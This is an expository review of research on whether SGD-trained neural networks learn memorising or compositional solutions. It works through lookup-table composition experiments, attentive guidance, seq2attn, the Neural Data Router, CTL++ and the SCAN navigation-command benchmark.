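# Memorisation versus compositional solutions in neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent

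## Memorising, composing and inductive bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights to fit examples, each of which pairs an input with its correct answer. A network with enough weights can usually fit all its examples in more than one way. It can store the answers, in effect as a lookup table, or it can carry out the operations that produce them, one after another. Both solutions achieve a perfect training score, and their outputs differ only on inputs outside the training set, for which a lookup table has no entry.

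Linguists and cognitive scientists were already arguing in the 1980s over whether neural networks could learn compositional solutions at all. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, recalls the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that anyone with the right rules for "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John". The narrower question here is which solution training finds when both a memorising and a compositional one fit the data, how often it finds each, and what changes the odds.

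### Two learners that agree on every example

Doubling a number and then adding one is a task made up of two basic operations, called atomic functions. Suppose the training set has four items: 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5, 4 gives 9 and 6 gives 13. One learner stores these pairs in a table and, for a missing input, returns the answer for the next smaller input in the table. Another learner doubles its input and adds one. Both get all four training items right, but given 5, the first returns 9 and the second returns 11. With more training items, both could still fit the training set perfectly, because the table can store the new items too.

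The procedure is a compositional solution, in which the weights compute each atomic function and apply them in the order the input specifies. The table is a memorising solution, which fits the training examples by storing answers. A less obvious way to memorise is to store a whole combination of functions instead of a whole input. For example, a learner could store the single formula 2x + 1 for "double, then add one", which would be right for every number, including 5. But it would have no formula for "add one, then double", while the procedure would turn 5 into 12.

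### What a training run does

A run begins with random weights, usually drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around zero. The typical size of these draws is the initialisation scale. The training program then shuffles the examples and takes them a few at a time. For each small batch it computes the network's answers, measures their error, and works out for every weight how steeply the error would rise if that weight grew a little. Each weight then takes a small step against its slope:

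new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The program repeats this for each batch, often for hundreds of passes (epochs) through the data. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Except where the difference matters, SGD here also includes variants such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes. Many runs add weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so penalises solutions that need large weights.

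A single random seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varies them separately, using five seeds for the weights and three for the order. Changing either seed did not affect accuracy on inputs like those in training. On inputs of a different kind, it often changed accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over ninety.

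*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports that, among 266 seeds, networks whose pretraining was stopped at nearly the same error still generalised very differently after fine-tuning. A further experiment combined the initial weights of each of ten seeds with the data orders of all ten. A seed's original score barely correlated with how its weights did with other orders (−0.12) or how its order did with other weights (0.02). This is evidence that initial weights and data order interact, but each combination was run only once, so the experiment supports little beyond that.

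### Inductive bias

An enormous number of weight settings fit the training examples, so something other than the examples must determine which one a training run reaches. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another, other than strict consistency" with the training data (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025).

For networks this can be exact. Call the training set S and fix a list E of inputs outside it. Two trained networks count as the same function f if they give the same answers on all of E, whatever their weights. The inductive bias of a training procedure, for that S, is then a probability distribution:

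P(f | S) = the probability that a run with a random seed, having fitted S without error, gives the answers f on E

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimate this quantity by training between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks from fresh random weights. They stop each network at the first epoch without training errors, discard the runs that never reach that point, and count how often each set of answers occurs. In the toy task, if E held only the number 5, and 700 of 1,000 seeds gave 11 while 300 gave 9 (invented figures), the procedure would assign probability 0.7 to 11, the compositional answer.

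The distribution depends on when training stops, because answers on E can keep changing after training error reaches zero. The extreme case is grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples. The distribution also describes only the network's answers, not the mechanism that produces them. If E holds only new numbers for "double, then add one", the stored formula 2x + 1 and the two-step procedure are the same f. A strong bias also need not come from SGD. Under the volume hypothesis, which *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) examines, the settings that generalise well fill most of the space of settings that fit the data, so almost any search would find them.

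### Where a bias can come from

A network with two weights is enough to show several sources of inductive bias. Suppose it computes a·x + b·y and is trained on one example, x = 1, y = 1, with answer 2. Every pair with a + b = 2 fits. The gradient is the same for both weights, so each step changes them equally and a − b stays constant. A run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run from (3, −3) ends at (4, −2). For the new input x = 1, y = 0, the two networks answer 1 and 4. This difference comes from the large initial weights in the second run, and it can't be detected from the training error, which is zero for both networks. Weight decay slowly removes the effect of the initial weights, because it shrinks a − b towards zero while the error gradient leaves a − b unchanged. The weights therefore drift close to (1, 1) long after the network has fitted the example.

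The solution also depends on the optimiser. If the example is instead x = 1, y = 2, answer 5, and both weights start at zero, plain SGD moves b twice as fast as a and ends at (1, 2). Adam's rescaling gives both weights equal steps, so it ends near (1.67, 1.67). *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues more generally that an optimiser affects which solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there.

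In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) prove that, for linear models of this kind, SGD starting from zero weights finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. They also warn against using this result to explain generalisation. On handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the norm of that solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

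Architecture, the way the network connects its units, can outweigh all of this. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks of roughly 1.7 million weights each on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters across the whole image; the other connected every unit in a layer to every unit in the next. Both fitted every training image. On new images, without weight decay, they scored 85.75 and 52.39 per cent. Weight decay added less than one point to either. (The learning rates differed as well, but hardly enough to account for thirty points.)

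The last of the usual sources of inductive bias is the data: which combinations occur, how many examples there are of each, and in what order they arrive. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) adds the choice of error measure to these sources.

Some sources of inductive bias rule out a function, and others only make it unlikely. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the second kind a soft inductive bias and illustrates it with a high-order polynomial whose coefficients are penalised more for higher powers of x. When the data points lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial is a straight line, although many more complicated curves also pass through them.

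It is tempting to conclude that training should favour composition because composition is simpler. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distrust this sort of explanation. How simple a single function is depends on the language that describes it, and they know of no theorem that ties any such measure to good generalisation. Wilson does rely on a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

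error on new inputs ≤ training error + Δ·√((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of examples, Δ the range of the error measure, and P(h) the probability assigned to the solution h before seeing the data. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The bound holds for any P chosen in advance, so it rewards a good match between P and the data, and short descriptions help only if the data have one. In any case the guarantee covers new inputs from the same source as the training examples. A combination that training never included falls outside it.

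### Three tests of increasing difficulty

Experimenters test for composition in different ways, and some memorising solutions pass the easier tests. In the table below, the training set for the two harder tests consists of three pairs of functions: "double, add one", "double, subtract two" and "triple, add one".

| Test | Example of a test item | A shortcut that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out input: a combination from training, with a new input | "double, add one" on 5, after training on 1, 2, 4 and 6 | a table of inputs and answers |
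| Held-out combination: familiar functions in a new pairing | "triple, subtract two" | one stored formula for each pair |
| Longer combination, or a function in a new position | "double, add one, triple"; "add one, double" | a separate copy of each function for each position |

The last shortcut is plausible in a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) because the input passes through a stack of layers, and a function learned in the lower layers is not automatically available in the upper ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds roughly this pattern in two-step factual questions. Networks answered them reliably when the second step resembled those in training and never when it did not.

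Two networks cannot be ranked by comparing one's score of 95 per cent on held-out inputs with the other's 60 per cent on longer combinations. Even within one test, the distance from the training data varies. Baroni describes a random split of SCAN, an artificial language of navigation commands, in which "look around left twice and jump right twice" is new as a whole, but both halves occur in training, alone and inside other commands. In another split, the network sees "jump" only by itself during training and is then tested on "jump twice".

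The form of the answer also matters. A direct model gives only the final result, while a step-by-step model also writes out the intermediate results and can then treat a long chain as a series of one-step problems.

### Random labels, and patterns before noise

Zhang and colleagues made memorisation a central topic by replacing the labels of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images with random ones and training ordinary classifiers on them with unchanged settings. Their convolutional network fitted 100 per cent of the random labels but scored 9.78 per cent on test images, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of random labels. Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of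 n points in d dimensions.

SGD can therefore reach memorising solutions without much trouble. This does not show that it memorises when the labels follow a rule, and the 85.75 per cent test accuracy with true labels suggests that it mostly does not. The experiment gives no evidence about composition, because the label of a photograph is not the output of known functions applied in a known order, and the test images correspond at best to held-out inputs. Wilson adds that the effect is not peculiar to networks, since a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, reproduces the CIFAR10 result.

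In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random strings, which can only be memorised, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. When trained on real text, the models memorised individual samples less once the data exceeded that capacity.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on a mixture of signal and noise by corrupting between 20 and 80 per cent of the examples in two image collections. When some labels were wrong, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the noise. They also trained networks for one epoch from each of 100 random initialisations and data orderings. Many real images were very consistently classified correctly or incorrectly across the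 runs, whereas with random inputs the differences between examples looked like chance. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels but did little to hinder learning from real ones.

A pattern in these experiments is whatever many images share, so learning patterns first does not imply learning composition first. In the toy task, 2x + 1 is also a pattern that many examples share, but a network that found it early would still fail on "add one, then double".

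*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) offers more relevant evidence, because its tasks have real intermediate steps. Small transformers were trained on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5 per cent of them with wrong sums. By step 4,000 the network gave the correct answer to nearly all the wrongly labelled items, although it had never seen those answers. It switched to the wrong sums only after step 5,000. Limited capacity did not force this order, since the 40,000 sums need about 13 bits each, roughly half a million in total, and Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 13 million bits for a transformer of the same depth and width. However, the accuracy refers to the first digit of the sum, which depends largely on the leading digits of the two numbers.

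The trained network still computed the correct answer for items whose wrong labels it had memorised. When Du and colleagues read out an intermediate layer on these items, they found the correct digit about half the time and the memorised wrong one about a tenth of the time. One layer later, the figures were close to 0 and 100 per cent. In a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", erasing the intermediate person from the network's internal state also damaged its recall of memorised wrong answers. Memorisation and composition are therefore not always alternatives, since a single network can compute the steps and store an exception on top of them. Du and colleagues do not claim that generalisation always comes first, and they name grokking as the case where memorisation does.

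## Lookup tables: 50,000 recurrent networks trained on one task

*Memorize or generalize?* (Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, 2018) used lookup tables as atomic functions. Each table assigns a three-bit string to every three-bit string, at random except that no two inputs share an output. A network can only learn such a table by rote, and the only regularity in the task is that longer tasks consist of shorter ones. If the function were doubling a number, a network could get a missing answer right by interpolating between neighbouring numbers, without separating the doubling from the step that follows it. The researchers trained 50,000 small networks, identical apart from their random starting weights and the randomness of training, and counted how many could supply answers missing from the training set.

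### Eight tables and sixty-four pairs

There are eight strings of three bits, and so 8! = 40,320 possible tables. Liška and colleagues drew eight of these at random and formed all 64 ordered pairs, including each table followed by itself. Their example uses two tables called g and c, with these entries among others:

| Input | Output of g | Output of c |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 010 | 100 |
| 001 | 110 | 000 |
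| 010 | 001 | 101 |

For the pair "g, then c", table g turns the input 000 into 010, and table c turns 010 into 101. The network also has to write out the intermediate string, so the full answer is 010101. According to a footnote, the results were stable when the networks had to give only the final three bits, so the choice between direct and step-by-step models made little difference here.

The training set included all eight inputs for each individual table but only six of the eight for each pair of tables. The other two inputs for each pair, 128 items in all, formed the test set. If 000 is withheld for "g, then c", a network can still work out the answer from the training set, which includes 000 → 010 for g and 010 → 101 for c. A network that has only memorised the pair's six training answers has no stored answer for 000.

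There are about 10²³¹ ways to complete the 128 withheld answers, and all of them fit the training set perfectly, but only one is correct. Each answer has six bits, and so 64 possible values, which gives 64¹²⁸ = 2⁷⁶⁸ completions. (This is arithmetic, not a figure from the paper.) In the notation P(f | S), the withheld items are the list E and each completion is a different f.

Most of those completions are implausible, so simple guessing strategies give a better baseline for judging a score. A network that applied the first table correctly and then guessed the final three bits at random would score 12.5 per cent on average. Another shortcut uses the fact that the tables are one-to-one. Applying two one-to-one tables in sequence also gives a one-to-one mapping, so the six known final strings leave only two strings for the two missing inputs. A network that guessed between them would score 50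 per cent on average without ever applying the second table, but it would practically never pass 90 per cent, even in 50,000 attempts. A score of 95 per cent is therefore strong evidence that the network reuses its tables, but a score of 40 per cent is only weak evidence of composition.

### A solution exists

The networks are recurrent, which means they process the input one character at a time with the same weights and carry information from one character to the next in a hidden state. The recurrent layer has 60 LSTM ("long short-term memory") units, which use gates to keep or discard stored information, and it feeds a second layer of ten units. For "g, then c" on 001, the input is the string "PCgc:001.". After the full stop, the network writes its answer one character at a time, and each character it writes becomes part of its next input.

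The failure of 50,000 training runs would be uninteresting if no setting of the weights could compose tables, so Liška and colleagues first designed a compositional solution by hand, for a version of the network with 29 recurrent units. Eight units mark the current table and eight mark the next one. Six hold the input string, three mark which output bit is due, and four store the bits already written. Once the network has written the output of table g, table c moves from "next" to "current" and the bits just written become the new input string.

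They trained the weights rather than setting them by hand. They first trained the recurrent layer on a million random strings of the right form to produce the prescribed hidden states at every step. Then they froze that layer and trained the remaining connections on a million examples of the eight single tables. The finished network answered 96 per cent of all single-table and paired items correctly, although it had never trained on any of the 64 pairs.

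Suitable weights therefore exist, and gradient descent can reach them when training supplies the hidden states. However, this supervision also taught the network how to compose tables. The random strings included the two-table format, so the network had already been trained to pass one table's output to the next and only had to learn the tables' contents from examples.

### The search

In the main experiment, the networks learned only from inputs and answers. Their starting weights were drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. Each network trained on a million single-table examples, then on a million more that mixed single tables with pairs. Most networks mastered the single tables in the first half of training and the pair items they were trained on in the second.

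The 50,000 networks averaged 19.6 per cent on the 128 withheld items. About 1,000 of them (2 per cent) scored above 80 per cent, and about 375 (0.75 per cent) scored above 90 per cent. At least one got every item right.

Liška and colleagues compared these scores with three baselines. Random characters scored zero. Six random bits followed by a full stop scored 0.01, in a column headed as a percentage. Six random bits are right once in 64 times, or 1.6 per cent, so the entry is presumably a proportion that should have read 0.016. The error matters little, because the third baseline is the hardest to beat. For that baseline, they trained 1,000 networks on pairs whose codes bore no consistent relation to the tables, to account for any answers a network could guess from the input string alone. These networks averaged 4.56 per cent, and none came close to 80 per cent, whereas about twenty would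 have reached it at the rate of the main experiment.

Even 375 successes amount to an enormous bias towards composition compared with a random choice among 2⁷⁶⁸ completions. But random choice is a weak baseline, and on these figures a single trained network would fail to compose more than 99 per cent of the time. It is unclear what the typical network did instead. The average score of 19.6 per cent is not far above the 12.5 per cent expected from applying the first table and guessing the rest, but Liška and colleagues scored only whole answers, so their figures cannot distinguish that failure from others.

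They also tested untrained networks with random weights, and none beat chance. This has little bearing on the volume hypothesis, which concerns only weight settings that already fit the training data. They proposed evolutionary search as the next step, which can select networks directly for generalisation.

### Composition without reading the code

Liška and colleagues tested whether networks that score 95 per cent on withheld inputs read the "g" and the "c" in "PCgc:001." and apply the tables they name. They trained another 5,000 networks with shuffled codes for the pairs, so "db" might now always stand for "a, then h". Each code still had one fixed meaning, but its letters no longer revealed it. The distribution of scores looked much the same as before, although the high scores should have vanished if the successful networks had depended on the letters.

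A network can work out from the training examples that "db" means applying table a and then table h, even though the letters themselves don't indicate this. Six examples carry the code "db", and each shows an input, an intermediate string and a final string. The steps from input to intermediate string match table a, and those from intermediate to final string match table h. If the network has one copy of each table that many pairs share, it only needs to store that "db" points to a and then to h. It can then get the two missing answers from the tables.

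Such a network stores 64 pointers, one for each pair, instead of 384 answers (six inputs for each pair). This is enough for held-out inputs but not for held-out pairs, because a pair that never occurred in training has no pointer. Liška and colleagues trained networks on some of the pairs and tested them on others, and they mention in a footnote, without giving figures, that these networks did not generalise well. By the definition used here, then, even the successful networks are only partly compositional. They compute the atomic functions, but they get the order from a memorised code and not from the letters of the input.

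Another variation left out the single tables. The pairs alone contain enough information to learn them. Each table comes first in eight pairs, with six inputs each, so each of its entries appears about six times in that position. Of 7,000 networks trained only on pairs, 5.55 per cent scored above 90, more than seven times the original rate. More networks also fell to the level of the baselines. Liška and colleagues conclude that successful networks probably do not use what they learned from the single tables and build their own versions while learning the pairs.

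That is plausible, though it goes against the intuition that parts should be taught before the whole. But dropping the single tables changed the order of the lessons and may also have changed how much practice the networks got on pairs, since Liška and colleagues do not give the length of these runs.

### Starting weights or the order of examples?

Liška and colleagues tested whether starting weights explain the difference between the 375 networks and the other 49,625. They took the starting weights of one network that had generalised perfectly and trained from them 1,000 more times, then did the same with the starting weights of one of the worst networks. The two distributions of scores were similar. They conclude that starting weights, at least within the range they tried, have very little effect, and that the random order in which the tasks arrive and the weights change decides the outcome.

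Good starting weights clearly did not guarantee success. The other half of the conclusion is less well supported, because two sets of starting weights are a small sample from 50,000 and each batch would contain few successful networks. At a rate of 0.75 per cent, a batch of 1,000 runs should contain seven or eight networks above 90. Counts of five in one batch and ten in the other could easily arise by chance, so the experiment could easily have missed starting weights that double the odds.

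Liška and colleagues inferred the role of data order by elimination, because they never held the order fixed while varying the initial weights. An interaction between weights and order, like the one in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, would explain equally well why initial weights that had led to a successful run lost their advantage when the researchers trained from them again.

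"Order" is also a loose term here. They trained each model "asynchronously on 40 CPUs in parallel", which probably means that many processors changed the same weights without waiting for one another. If so, the sequence of updates depended on hardware timing, and no seed could reproduce it. The optimiser is also unclear, because one passage names Adam and another calls the procedure stochastic gradient descent. The most likely reading is Adam with an update after every example, but optimisers can lead to different solutions, so a replication would have to try both.

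The finding also concerns different random draws of the initial weights at a single scale. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) reports that the scale itself largely determines which solution a transformer reaches.

The most serious limitation is that all 50,000 networks learned the same eight tables. (The paper uses five sets of tables, but only for 50 networks that illustrate the progress of training.) Random tables overlap by accident, and some sets may be easier to disentangle than others. The success rate of 0.75 per cent is precise for this set, since the sampling error on 375 successes is only about five per cent of that rate, but the rate for another set might be several times higher or lower.

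Later descriptions of the result omit most of this detail. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) fairly summarises it as a very small fraction of compositional networks among many. Baan, Leible and colleagues write in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019) that such networks "rarely, if ever" find a compositional solution. That may be right for held-out combinations, but the search did find some compositional solutions when tested on held-out inputs.

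### Labels for where to look

The next researchers to take up the task tried to make a compositional solution more likely instead of repeating the search. In *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018) changed what the network is trained to do but kept its architecture. They used an encoder-decoder, a pair of recurrent networks in which the encoder reads the input and the decoder writes the answer. Attention links the two. At each output step, the decoder computes weights over the input positions that sum to one, and receives the average of the encoder's states under those weights.

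In their version of the task each string and each table name is a single symbol, as in "001 t2 t1". The target is the input string, then the result of t2, then the result of t1. A compositional reader would look at the string while writing the first symbol, at t2 while writing the next, and at t1 while writing the last. Attentive guidance adds a penalty for looking elsewhere:

penalty = −(1/T) · Σₜ log(attention at step t on the correct input position)

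where T is the number of output steps. If the decoder puts half its attention on the correct position, that step contributes −log 0.5, or about 0.69. At 99 per cent the contribution is about 0.01. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the usual error on the answers.

Hupkes and colleagues also made the test harder. Besides two inputs from each pair, they withheld eight pairs completely, and they showed two tables, t7 and t8, only on their own during training. They then searched over network sizes and types of attention. Without guidance, no configuration averaged more than 30 per cent across the withheld data, although all of them fitted the training set almost perfectly. With guidance, the best configuration was close to perfect on held-out inputs, did well on held-out pairs, and scored slightly lower on pairs containing t7 or t8. These final scores come from eight runs on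 four newly generated data sets, so they do not depend on one lucky choice of tables.

Baan and colleagues trained five more networks of each kind and give the score of every run:

| Test | Five networks without guidance | Five networks with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | 20–23% | 100% |
| Held-out pairs | 16–25% | 100% |
| Pairs with t7 or t8 | 3–7% | 85–98% |
| Pairs made only of t7 and t8 | 0–6% | 69–97% |

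The unguided scores on held-out inputs are close to the original search's average of 19.6 per cent, although these networks have 512 hidden units and the original ones had 60. Five runs are too few to confirm or contradict the small group of successes, because if 0.75 per cent of runs succeed, there is about a 96 per cent chance that none of the five will.

Baan and colleagues investigated why training misses the compositional solution by combining parts of guided and unguided networks, which differ only in their weights. They froze a guided network's encoder or decoder inside an unguided network and retrained the rest without guidance. Scores on pairs made only of t7 and t8 stayed at 2 per cent, so training on the ordinary error signal did not produce the other half of a compositional network even when one half was already in place.

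The compositional solution does not need a large network either. When Hupkes and colleagues kept only the most strongly connected 5 per cent of a guided network's neurons, about 26 in the encoder and 26 in the decoder, accuracy on the same hard test fell to 12 per cent. After 20 more epochs of training, it rose to 92.5 per cent, above the full network's 82.3. They report that small guided networks trained from random weights do not generalise this well. The extra neurons appear to help the network learn the solution but contribute little to carrying it out.

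As Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge, the method requires someone to label the correct position for every output step, and for most real tasks nobody knows it. The labels also supply much of what the network was meant to discover, namely that the input has parts and that it should process them one at a time. On chains of more than two tables, the guided networks' attention became less focused and their accuracy dropped quickly. When the experimenters supplied the correct attention directly, accuracy was almost always perfect, even on very long chains. So the networks could apply the tables repeatedly but had not learned where to attend in inputs longer than those they had trained on.

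### A decoder that receives one symbol at a time

In *Transcoding compositionally*, Korrel, Dankers and colleagues (2019) built the restriction into the network instead of using the labels. In an ordinary encoder-decoder, the decoder starts from a summary of the entire input, so it can treat "001 t1 t2" as a single item and recall a stored answer. To prevent this, their design, seq2attn, starts the decoder from the same fixed vector for every input. A third recurrent network, the transcoder, selects one input position per output step and passes on only the symbol at that position, without the context the encoder added. The decoder then multiplies its state by this symbol's vector, so each output depends strongly on the current symbol.

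Ten networks of this design scored 100 per cent on all three tests that Hupkes and colleagues introduced. Ten ordinary networks, with settings from an equally broad search, averaged 38 per cent on held-out inputs, 43 per cent on held-out pairs and 8 per cent on pairs with t7 or t8.

Adding the components to the ordinary network in different combinations shows that memorisation is prevented mainly by limiting what reaches the decoder. Passing on the bare symbol, without its context, raised the score on held-out inputs to 82.5 per cent on its own. Adding the transcoder as well raised the scores on held-out inputs and held-out pairs to 100 per cent, but the score on pairs with t7 or t8 only to 41 per cent. Forcing the attention onto a single position did not help on its own, as Hupkes and colleagues had already found.

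A network with every component except the forced choice of a single position had a mean score of 66.67 per cent on each of the three tests, with a standard deviation of 47.14. Three runs scoring 100, 100 and 0 would give exactly these figures. If that is what happened, whether a run succeeded completely or failed completely still depended on chance, even with most of the restrictions built into the network.

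Korrel and colleagues also measured the bias without relying on withheld items. They falsified the training answers to three of the eight inputs of "t1, then t2", so that a network could fit them only by memorising exceptions. Between about the fifth and fifteenth epochs, seq2attn networks gave the rule-based answer to up to all eight inputs, including the three with falsified answers. They learned the exceptions later. The ordinary network also learned the exceptions, but without a comparable phase of applying the rule. The transformers that Du and colleagues trained on addition also applied the rule before learning the exceptions. In the lookup task this order depended on the architecture, which is evidence against it being a general property of gradient descent.

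### Longer chains

In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) trained networks on chains of one to five tables and tested them on chains of nine and ten. They used nine random tables over eight symbols, and the networks gave only the final answer. In the forward version, the input is the symbol followed by the tables in the order they are applied. The backward version reverses the whole sequence.

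An ordinary transformer answered every forward test item correctly when the chain was no longer than those in training. On chains of nine and ten tables it scored 13 per cent, about chance for eight symbols. In the backward version it averaged 82 per cent on the shorter chains, with a standard deviation of 39 over five seeds. Four perfect runs and one at chance would produce those figures, so here too one seed in five may have failed.

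Csordás and colleagues think a transformer needs several things to build long chains. Every table must be available at every step, which they arrange by using the same weights in all layers. There must be at least as many layers as steps. A position in the sequence must also be able to wait until its input is ready. For this they add a copy gate to each layer:

new state = gate × computed update + (1 − gate) × old state

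When a gate is zero, the position passes through the layer unchanged. Each gate starts almost closed, at about 0.05, so the network does very little at first and training has to open the gates where they are useful.

Their other addition, geometric attention, favours the nearest match. Each input position j gets a matching score Pⱼ between 0 and 1, and its attention weight is

Pⱼ × the product of (1 − Pₖ) over all positions k that are closer

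If two positions both match with a score of 0.9 and no other nearby position matches, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With both geometric attention and the gate, the network, called the Neural Data Router, scored 100 per cent on the long chains in both directions in all five runs. With geometric attention but no gate, it scored 16 per cent forward and 15 per cent backward. With the gate and a more conventional encoding of relative positions, it scored 99 per cent forward but 19 per cent backward.

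Depth also made a large difference. Networks with 8, 10 and 14 layers were all perfect on chains of up to five tables, but they scored 23, 75 and 100 per cent on the long forward chains. A network that applies one table per layer cannot apply ten tables in eight layers, whatever solution it has learned, so these scores are little evidence that shallow networks tend to memorise.

One of the baselines, a plain LSTM with no special attention and no labels, also scored 100 per cent on the long forward chains with every seed. This result is the most directly relevant to the original 2018 search, in which fewer than one in a hundred LSTMs reached 90 per cent on chains of two.

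The amount of training data may be the main reason the two experiments had different results, though they also differ in many other respects, including the size of the networks and the use of one symbol where the earlier task had three separate bits. Liška and colleagues trained their networks on 384 of the 512 possible items with two tables, and storing that many answers takes little capacity. Csordás and colleagues used 53,704 training examples, about 140 times as many. For the longest chains, stored pointers would not help either. Nine tables give 9⁵ = 59,049 different chains of five, so a five-table chain that occurs in training usually does so with only one of its eight inputs, and storing a pointer for it would save nothing over storing the answer. If so, the low success rate of 2018 reflects a data set small enough to memorise, more than any tendency of gradient descent to avoid compositional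 solutions. This remains a conjecture, because nobody in this line of work has changed the number of combinations while keeping everything else fixed.

The plain LSTM's success depends on the order of the input. It scored 22 per cent on the backward version, where all the tables come before the symbol they apply to. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the input from both ends, scored 100 per cent on both versions because one of its two directions always matches the order of computation.

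### New patterns of familiar tables

Test chains can differ from training chains in how they combine tables as well as in length. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in *CTL++*, divided the tables into two groups and controlled which group could follow which. In the repeating variant, each training chain uses tables from only one group, and the test chains alternate between the groups. In the alternating variant, the training chains alternate and each test chain stays within one group. Every table occurs in training, including by itself, and only the pattern of combination is new.

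The table below puts the accuracies on these tests, averaged over 25 seeds, next to the earlier results on long chains.

| Network | Long chains, forward | Long chains, backward | Trained within groups, tested across | Trained across groups, tested within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Transformer | 13% | 12% | 75% | 21% |
| Neural Data Router | 100% | 100% | 75% | 34% |

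On average, the Neural Data Router, which was built to extend chains, was no better than an ordinary transformer at crossing between groups, but scores varied widely between seeds. When trained within groups and tested across them, eight of the router's 25 seeds and five of the transformer's 25 scored above 95 per cent. No seed of either network reached that level when trained across groups.

This time the experimenters could see how successful seeds differed from failed ones. Each table is one-to-one, so it produces a given symbol, say 6, from exactly one input. Csordás and colleagues fed in that input for each table and compared the network's internal representations of the resulting 6. In a failed run, there were two distinct representations, one for each group of tables. Composing tables within a group still worked, because each table had been trained on the 6 its own group produces.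 When a 6 passed from one group to the other, the receiving table got a vector it had never had as input and gave a wrong answer. In successful runs, all tables shared one representation of each symbol.

The training error does not penalise the split representation. The experimenters had expected the tables' shared input vectors and output layer to be enough to produce a common code, but in most transformer runs they were not. In a further variant, some tables followed both groups during training. The Neural Data Router reached 100 per cent only when half of all tables did so and most symbols appeared in both contexts.

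In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), LSTMs failed to compose random one-to-one functions in a setting where transformers succeeded, so the table does not support a general conclusion that recurrent networks compose and transformers do not. Sharing weights across layers does not guarantee composition either. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) tests two kinds of looped transformer, which run the same layers repeatedly and can take extra steps for longer chains. On a task that applies a polynomial repeatedly modulo m, one kind handled longer chains for every composite m tested, but for only one prime, 11. The other failed for all the primes and some of the composite numbers.

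## SCAN: navigation commands that networks fit without analysing

SCAN is the artificial language of navigation commands described in Baroni's survey. Unlike random lookup tables, it has regular parts. For example, "twice" repeats any action. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced the language in *Generalization without Systematicity* and trained recurrent networks to translate its commands into sequences of actions. The main networks fitted more than 99 per cent of their training commands, but their accuracy on new commands depended almost entirely on which ones the researchers had held back.

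### 102 phrases, joined in pairs

SCAN has 13 input words and six actions. The verbs "jump", "walk", "run" and "look" each stand for one action, and "turn left" and "turn right" stand for the actions LTURN and RTURN. The other words modify or join these. Take the command "jump opposite left after walk around left". "After" reverses the order, so the second half comes first. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. The full answer has eleven actions:

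LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

Every command is either one phrase or two phrases joined by "and" or "after". Four of the verbs can stand alone or take one of six directions ("left", "opposite left", "around left" and the same for "right"), while the fifth, "turn", always needs a direction. Any phrase can also end in "twice" or "thrice". This gives (4 × 7 + 6) × 3 = 102 phrases and 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands, the total Lake and Baroni report.

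A network could therefore translate the whole language by memorising the translations of 102 phrases and learning how "and" and "after" combine them. It would not need a general rule for "twice" or "around".

### Why the random split is easy and "jump" is not

Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent encoder-decoder networks, varying the type of unit, the size, the amount of dropout and the use of attention. They trained each configuration about five times, on 100,000 presentations with the Adam optimiser. When they put a random 80 per cent of the commands into the training set, the best configuration correctly translated 99.8 per cent of the rest.

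An LSTM trained on only 4 per cent of the language, about 840 commands, got roughly 93 per cent of the others right. With 2 per cent, it got 54 per cent right. Even in that small sample, every phrase that the test required had already occurred in training, eight times on average. The network could therefore do well on the random split by joining familiar phrases in new pairs, which Lake and Baroni call a "mix-and-match" strategy, but its high accuracy doesn't prove that it did so.

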